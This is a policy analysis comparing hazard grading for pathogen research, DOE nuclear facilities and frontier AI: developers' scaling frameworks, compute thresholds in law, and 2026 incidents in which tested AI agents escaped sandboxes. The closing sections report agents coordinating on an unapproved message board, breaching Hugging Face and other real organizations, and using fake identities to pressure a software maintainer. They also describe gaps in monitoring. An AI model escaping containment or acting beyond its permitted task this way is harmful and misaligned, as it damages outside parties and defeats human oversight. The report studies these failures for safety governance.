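An organism's risk group number does not always match the biosafety level for working with it. A laboratory starts from the risk group and then considers what its staff will do with the organism. For example, staff can test patients' swabs for the virus that causes COVID-19 at level 2, but they need level 3 to grow it, because growing it produces far more virus. This two-step process resembles DOE's initial and final categorization.

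Both scales are most reliable for organisms that have already infected people. If researchers combine parts of two viruses, there is no record of how the new virus spreads or how ill it makes people. The US government has therefore had a separate review for experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

### The 2017 framework

The review grew out of two experiments published in 2012, in which researchers altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Safety failures at federal laboratories in 2014 added to the concern. In one, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed they had killed.

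In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for research it funds, and GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) gives its definitions. A potential pandemic pathogen is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counts as "enhanced" if it results from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Pathogens that occur in nature do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are.

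The agency funding the research, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), first decides whether it reasonably anticipates that a project will create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it refers the proposal to HHS, which reviews the risks and benefits and gives the agency a nonbinding recommendation. Under the framework, HHS reviews only the proposals that the agency refers.

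By January 2023 HHS had reviewed three proposals, all referred by NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. That is very few given that NIH's infectious disease institute alone awarded about $3.9 billion in research grants in 2021, but the definition of qualifying research is narrow, and most of those grants had nothing to do with altering dangerous viruses. Nobody has independently counted the projects that should have qualified, so it is unclear whether NIH missed any.

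GAO's central criticism was that HHS had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" means. Two officials could read the same proposal and reach different decisions, and HHS could not be sure that it was seeing every project it should. GAO recommended that HHS write one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO also wanted HHS to tell Congress, researchers and the public more about who the reviewers are and what expertise they have. HHS accepted one of GAO's three recommendations and neither agreed nor disagreed with the other two.

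### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, received about $8 million from NIH in three awards between 2014 and 2021. It passed $1.8 million of this to eight partners, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Part of the work was to find out which bat coronaviruses might infect people, and researchers built hybrid viruses to test this.

NIH decided not to refer the research to HHS. Its staff concluded that the work did not involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen and was not reasonably anticipated to create one, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). But NIH added a condition to the grant. If a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as much as the virus it was based on, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with it and notify NIH immediately.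 NIH had first set this limit in 2016, before the framework existed, when it was deciding whether an earlier funding pause covered the grant.

In a 2021 letter to Congress, NIH defended its decision by saying that the bat coronaviruses in the research had not been shown to infect humans, so the work did not fit the definition. On this view, officials have to classify a proposal by what they know when they read it, and a bat virus with no record of human infection is unlikely to cause a pandemic.

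Critics such as Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, argue that the research did fit the framework's definition. The definition concerns the virus that results from an experiment, so the starting virus need not already be dangerous to people. The researchers also tested hybrids in mice with the human version of the receptor that these viruses use to enter cells. They ran these tests because they did not know whether the viruses could infect people, so the lack of evidence that they could is hard to rely on.

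A critic can argue that NIH would not have set the growth limit without seeing a real chance of enhanced growth. NIH can reply that a sensible funder guards against outcomes it does not expect, and that faster growth in a mouse does not make a virus a pandemic threat. NIH's reply is reasonable, but without a standard for "reasonably anticipated" nobody can say how large a chance should have triggered a referral. The inspector general did not rule on the classification, but did recommend that NIH check whether staff at its infectious disease institute were following their own policy of referring doubtful cases.

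The auditors found clearer problems with how the condition worked. NIH gave EcoHealth little guidance on complying with it. EcoHealth's progress report for the grant's fifth year was late, and NIH did not follow up until nearly two years after the due date. NIH concluded only then that an experiment had reached the limit and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately.

EcoHealth disputed that the report was late and that the virus had shown enhanced growth. It said it had started filing the report in July 2019, but the auditors found no evidence that the upload was finished then. It also disagreed about how to measure growth and said its report for the previous year had contained similar results, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. NIH replied that including a result in a scheduled report does not count as immediate notification. The auditors did not judge the science,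 so their findings do not establish whether the virus had enhanced growth in the sense the condition intended.

The condition could have made up for an uncertain classification, because it gave NIH a reason to look again if the research went differently than expected. But it depended on EcoHealth recognizing and reporting the result, and on NIH noticing when a report did not arrive. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists only one of the audit's 15 recommendations as open, which is that NIH define what it considers immediate.

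### What followed the framework

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that would replace the 2017 framework on 6 May 2025. It covered research funded by any federal agency and required researchers and their institutions to identify risky projects before the funding agency decided. It also addressed GAO's main complaint with a new definition of "reasonably anticipated", which covers any outcome that experts in the field would expect with more than a trivial likelihood, even if they are far from certain.

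The day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. The order's definition covers research that seeks or achieves certain dangerous results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the consequences for society could be significant. A project can therefore now come under the rules because of a result its funder didn't anticipate.

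A suspension is simpler than a graded review, but officials still have to decide which projects it covers, and covering too many can halt research that advances science. *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota, describes a later GAO review of such research. GAO found that the research had advanced scientists' understanding of how pathogens infect people and animals, although experts disagreed about its practical benefits. GAO again asked HHS to publish more about how it evaluates the risks.

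### Comparing the cases

| | Tokaimura | Boulder | EcoHealth grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the hazard | Government licensing reviewers | NRC licensing staff and NIST's safety officer | NIH staff |
| What they judged it by | Whether the equipment could fail | Mass, and whether the material was solid and encapsulated | Whether they expected an enhanced pathogen |
| What this left out | Workers breaking the mass limit | Loose powder in breakable glass, and untrained users | Disputed; critics say it left out what the hybrid viruses might do |
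| What the work went without | Criticality alarm, inspections, disaster plan | Hazard review, training, spill procedures | Review by HHS |

In all three cases, someone had information after the work was judged low hazard that should have prompted them to review that judgment. JCO's managers knew that workers were not following the approved procedure, the Boulder researchers saw that their plutonium was a powder, and EcoHealth had the growth results. DOE's USQ process would require a contractor in this situation to stop and check.

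A similar duty would probably have helped most in Boulder, where nobody was hiding anything and one call to a qualified expert could have stopped the experiment. It would have helped less at JCO, which deliberately kept its second procedure from the regulator, so only an inspection was likely to reveal the change. EcoHealth's NIH grant already included such a duty, but nobody followed up promptly on a missing report.

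The cases vary in how strongly they show under-classification. The Tokaimura reviewers ruled out the accident that later happened. The Boulder license set a mass limit much too high for a loose powder, and the researchers skipped the review that might have caught this. Whether NIH misclassified the EcoHealth grant depends on how one reads a definition that HHS left vague.

None of the cases shows how often low grades are wrong. Investigators studied Tokaimura and Boulder because of accidents, and the inspector general audited EcoHealth's grants because of concerns about them. Low-hazard laboratories where nothing goes wrong are seldom investigated, nor is work that was graded too high. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes an overlooked warning seem more obvious than it was.

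To estimate the error rate, a regulator would have to have independent reviewers regrade a random sample of low-graded projects without knowing the original grades. In its work on the 2017 framework, GAO could count the three proposals that NIH referred, but not the ones that NIH should have referred and did not.

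## How AI developers and laws grade scrutiny

Companies that build advanced AI must judge how dangerous a model is before anyone has seen what it can do, as NIH had to with hybrid viruses. The largest developers grade a model by its capabilities, which they measure in tests and interpret with expert judgment. Legislators have mostly relied on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a company can calculate it without testing the model.

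Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first capability-based policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union (EU) then built on these policies.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic originally sorted models into numbered AI safety levels. In 2024 it redefined a level as a set of safeguards. In February 2026 it stopped listing the controls that future levels would need because it found such lists too rigid. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds instead.

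| Threshold | A model crosses it if... | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Block dangerous requests, control access, and guard the model against theft |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | it can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply at least the same protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers |
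| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | people rely on it so heavily, and it has so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Report on the model's behavior, the monitoring and the remaining risk |
| Automated research | it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and review all critical development work, strengthen security, and get an outside review |

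Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In version 3 of its policy, it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises only the first. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. GovAI judged that being honest about these limits was better than making commitments the company would not keep.

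This makes Anthropic's response to a hazard depend partly on its competitors. DOE's programmatic mission factor has a similar effect. Anthropic at least puts its reasoning on record. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve the decision.

In ordinary cases Anthropic's own experts assess the risk, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the trust receive the decision afterwards. Anthropic publishes the results in a Risk Report every three to six months.

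The tests behind these decisions are inconclusive near a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the automated research threshold. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its page of policy updates that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, which was a sensible way to handle a doubtful grade.

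Anthropic has also revised the threshold twice since February. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but scarcer chips and harder problems slow it down by as much, so that the overall pace of progress stays constant. Anthropic reasons that the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. This is a fair way to predict runaway acceleration, but a company in this position would already depend on AI for much of its research, which makes sabotage a greater concern. The separate threshold for misaligned AI would have to cover that risk.

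Anthropic issued five versions of the policy in less than five months, whereas DOE took 26 years to replace its 1992 categorization standard. Quick revision suits a fast-changing technology, but it also lets the company change the thresholds it has to meet without outside approval, although it must publish the changes.

### OpenAI's High and Critical

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, grades models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. Both concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

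In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards.

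OpenAI measures a model's capability much as DOE estimates unmitigated consequences. Its evaluators test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. They consider safeguards only afterwards, when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce that risk. DeepMind reviews the safety argument before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels and, for advanced AI research capabilities, also before large-scale internal use.

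At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a grade and safeguards. Company leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The number of specialists who do the underlying work is uncertain. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

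OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release, conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. DOE has no equivalent rule, so a contractor cannot weaken its own controls because a plutonium laboratory elsewhere is badly run.

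### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on internal tests and expert assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed the grade in *Path to Astra*, making Astra its first Critical model.

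In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still planning the update on 18 August, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated back to 2023. When the first Critical model arrived, the company therefore had to write the standard and meet it at the same time.

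OpenAI did stop much of the work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. A significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, while others that met the new requirements continued. Whether this was the promised halt depends on when OpenAI's safeguards counted as "specified", which only OpenAI could decide. A DOE contractor in the same position would have needed the government to approve its safety basis before starting.

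The grade still had a practical effect. For more than three weeks, OpenAI treated a possibility as if it were real. This is more cautious than waiting for proof, and it matches how DOE requires contractors to handle a suspected error in a safety analysis.

### Outside checks on the grade

No regulator approves these grades, but both companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information a reasonable safety researcher would need. Anthropic's own officials judge whether the model crosses the threshold, and they or the trust judge the redactions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but cannot block a model.

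In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators will have access to some of the materials OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the agreements to an accord that it and other companies had signed with the White House.

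Apollo is sending six people for four months, and the terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

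These evaluators have roughly the role that DNFSB has at DOE's defense sites, but the law gives DNFSB its access, while the evaluators depend on a contract with the company they examine.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators grade AI models by the computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for large developers.

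| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | August 2025 for new general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Company revenue | No threshold | More than $500 million in the previous year for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million in the previous year |
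| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

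None of the three laws requires a developer to get a permit before training or releasing a model. Under all three, the developer calculates whether its own model passes the law's threshold. In the EU, the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it.

The EU's method has two steps, much like DOE's. A model first gets a provisional grade based on its compute, and the developer can then argue that it poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission decides, and it can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria that include the number of business users and performance on tests. In this respect the EU's procedure is better than DOE's categorization standard, which makes raising a facility's category only a recommendation.

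California and New York have no such second step. Their revenue thresholds do not measure hazard either, since a company with $400 million in revenue could train the same model as one with $600 million. Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply, which is reasonable to consider when the requirement is mostly paperwork. In California, smaller companies that exceed the compute threshold must still report on new models and serious incidents.

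The laws also cover some risks that companies had stopped grading. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote separately to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice, includes harmful manipulation as a risk category. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

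### Compute as inventory

Compute has the same function in these laws as the quantity of radioactive material has in DOE's initial categorization. It is a single number that a company can know before anything happens. For many models, a standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 17 trillion pieces of text would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵, operations. Each piece of text is about the length of a short word. A regulator could check the figure against the hardware. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40 percent of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about a month.

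AI laws that set thresholds by training compute have no equivalent of DOE's dose calculation for estimating harm. NNSA and DNFSB's staff disagreed about an input to that calculation, but they agreed on the formula. No agreed formula connects the number of operations used in training to a model's capabilities, or those capabilities to deaths. Legislators chose round powers of ten near or above the size of the largest training runs of the time.

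DOE also sets a separate threshold for each substance, whereas compute laws count training operations the same way whether the developer trains on novels or virus genomes. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was an exception, with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

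### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about half a year earlier. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the later stage in which a model practices solving problems, and could do this faster with a smaller model. A legal threshold on training compute set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

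OpenAI does not publish these figures, so the comparison rests on Epoch's inferences. Epoch also expected the reversal to be temporary, because developers would soon scale up both stages, so it does not show that compute and capability are unrelated. The reversal is still a problem for a law with a single cutoff, because it shows that ranking by compute can be wrong for two models released months apart by the same company.

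Better methods have a similar effect. Anthropic's example of progress is a year in which developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient. This is like using nine times as much compute, but the compute counted under the law would only triple. After two such years, the effective increase would be 81-fold and the legal count would have risen only ninefold. A fixed threshold would miss a larger share of the progress each year.

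Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic reassessed a model when its "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of post-training improvements. The company also dropped a rule that its tests should leave a margin for a sixfold increase, because it could not predict capabilities that precisely. The July 2026 policy has no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes its reports on a regular schedule and adds an analysis when it judges a model significantly more capable or, for internal models, significantly riskier.

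Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. A developer can give a model better tools, let it spend more time on each problem, or run thousands of copies together. When DOE grades a facility, it counts the largest amount of material the facility may hold, but a model's legal grade is the same whether its developer runs one copy or 10,000.

### Proposals to replace or defend it

OpenAI made the most recent proposal in a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) described the post on 1 December. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. The post leaves open who would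 enforce the limits.

OpenAI would base these limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), together with other tests. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/8 in another, its perplexity over the two is (1/2 × 1/8)^(−1/2) = 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Perplexity indicates ability better than compute does, because it reflects improvements in data and algorithms as well as the size of the training run.

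Perplexity has two weaknesses that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged to TechCrunch, according to InfoCom. Laboratories would have trouble comparing their figures, and perplexity does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so it would miss much of what made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code. Outsiders can check compute, so replacing it with perplexity would lose that main advantage without fixing compute's main defect.

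*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that lawmakers regulate companies instead of individual models, with a trigger such as how much a company spends on AI research. Such rules would cover the unreleased models and internal experiments of any large developer, however it trained them. They would miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, for example by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

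The older debate was about whether to use compute thresholds at all. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler replied to this kind of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommended using compute only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

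Heim and Koessler have the better argument on the narrower use of compute as a filter. A developer knows the compute before training begins, when it can still prepare, but can test capabilities only once a model exists. Compute is also hard to dispute. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", a model's ability and tendency to perform differently in tests than in real use, among the problems it is studying, and sandbagging can't change how many operations the developer performed. But a filter works only if someone then examines the flagged models more closely, and under the state laws the developer does that itself.

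### The methods side by side

| | DOE nuclear facilities | Developers' frameworks | Compute laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Radioactive material, added up as a sum of ratios | What a model can do in tests, plus expert judgment | Training operations, and revenue in the US states |
| Who sets the thresholds | DOE | The developer | Legislators, and the Commission in the EU |
| Who assigns the grade | The contractor, with DOE's approval for a downgrade to below HC-3 | The developer's leaders | The developer, though the Commission can overrule it in the EU |
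| Do safeguards lower the grade? | No | No, but they affect what the developer decides to do | No |
| Link from measure to harm | A dose calculation | A scenario written by the developer | No agreed formula |
| What a high grade triggers | A safety analysis that DOE must approve, and binding limits | Safeguards that the developer judges sufficient | Published plans, risk assessments and incident reports |
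| What happens after a change | The USQ process | A new assessment if the developer considers the change significant | The developer counts any further training |

### Work without a grade

The developers' frameworks cover released models most fully. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every model it has released, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it poses significantly greater risks than earlier models. Models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualify. The reports need not cover a model that researchers are still training or testing and have not deployed, even inside the company.

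OpenAI's 2025 framework covers new frontier models planned for release, significant internal agents, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. It exempts most smaller models derived from a model already graded below High. If forecasts during development suggest a severe risk, OpenAI selects an unfinished version for testing. The Safety Advisory Group, which also applies the grades, decides whether a model needs grading in doubtful cases.

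Training and testing had much weaker rules than release. Until August 2026, OpenAI mostly monitored its largest training runs and internal use of its best models, and did not monitor every training or test run in which a model used tools. It changed this after a July incident in which agents in one of its tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's new rules grade the work as well as the model. The company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. It also began monitoring all tool-using tests and all reinforcement learning (training by reward) with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Work with Astra, and any other work related to cyberattacks, must also meet the strictest security requirements. Computing power is a reason not to monitor every model this way, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as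 much as the work it covers. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by November the company had extended monitoring to all internal use with tools and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI also began requiring an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe, for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

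The laws leave wider gaps. The EU AI Act does not apply to models built solely for scientific research, and its recitals exclude a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. California's law covers internal use through the risk summaries that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But if a university group or a start-up gives a model trained with 10²⁴ operations access to the internet and hacking tools, none of the three laws assigns a compute-based grade, unless the European Commission singles out the model.

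## AI incidents during work treated as contained

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that AI agents had acted against real companies or people during tests of their hacking ability. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The posts announcing these incidents show what the testers had assumed, but give no formal hazard grade for the tests.

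Hacking tests start with less protection than a public product has. To measure the most a model can do, testers switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They rely mainly on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents away from real systems. The test is meant to find out how capable the model is, so testers can't justify a low hazard grade by assuming the model is harmless. A low grade has to depend on the sandbox, and DOE does not let contractors lower a category by counting on safety systems in this way.

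### A routine test at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI called this "routine testing" in its technical report on the incident. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some from its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

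About 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken a limited amount of internal data. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

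OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives no hazard grade for the test, but the technical report explains how the company chose its containment rules, which varied by job. Some jobs had no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or software downloads. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". Its explanation does not mention stricter rules for more capable models.

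The test was in several ways more hazardous than ordinary use of the same models. OpenAI let some agents spend far more effort on a task than its customers' agents can, and it launched tens of thousands of agents. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 were 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those the agents discussed on the message board, because agents that got stuck kept looking for other ways to pass. A HAZOP team working through its guide words would probably have asked what an agent does when a task has no solution.

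OpenAI also had not applied its better safeguards to these tests. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not cover them. When it later reran the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors for its review using what it knew about the incident.

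### The warnings before July

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared internal service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

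On 4 July the agents' activity knocked that service offline. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

At a DOE facility, the June alert would have counted as a potential inadequacy, because it contradicted the assumption that the agents were isolated from one another. The contractor could not have resumed normal work until it had evaluated the problem. OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and restarted within days. It says it did not yet understand what the message board implied for containment, and that the leaders handling the July response did not know how significant the board was. As in Boulder, the information that should have changed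 the grade did not reach the people who could act on it.

### An open connection at Anthropic's testing partner

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated to April. All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

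In the most serious incident, four runs against the same organization obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, malicious code that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had reached two organizations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic explains more explicitly than OpenAI why the work had seemed safe. It writes that a test "may appear to be low-risk" because it contains only fictional targets. It adds that testing without the usual safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". But for about three months, nobody checked the containment well enough to find an open connection.

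Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, says the company had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic therefore ranked its tests in some way, but neither post says how the tests that went wrong were ranked or who ranked them.

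Anthropic ran the tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic but would not protect outsiders if the isolation failed. A DOE contractor also has to consider people outside the site.

The six runs were about one in every 23,500. The risk of a single run could have seemed negligible, but developers run these tests so often that rare failures become likely. DOE's warning against dismissing accidents below a fixed probability applies here too.

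OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had reached the public internet during tests run by the same company, Irregular, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one test scenario, which the company says it fixed before Anthropic's disclosure. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three incidents in three different fictional scenarios, and Irregular has not said how many incidents there were. Developers that share a testing company have a common weakness, much like two laboratories with shared ventilation, which DOE would not treat as independent.

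### Internet access by design at AISI

AISI's case differs because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' hacking filters.

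In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, and stopped every run within an hour.

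Of the three, only AISI describes a hazard judgment made beforehand that later became outdated. It says the risk of open access was "judged to be acceptable" for earlier models, and that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so its hacking tests had the loosest controls. Its reason was realism, which resembles DOE's programmatic mission factor more than any measure of hazard.

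AISI's figures suggest how much the hazard depended on the model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

A grade based only on the test setup would have been the same for every row. But the numbers are small, and the runs were not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution.

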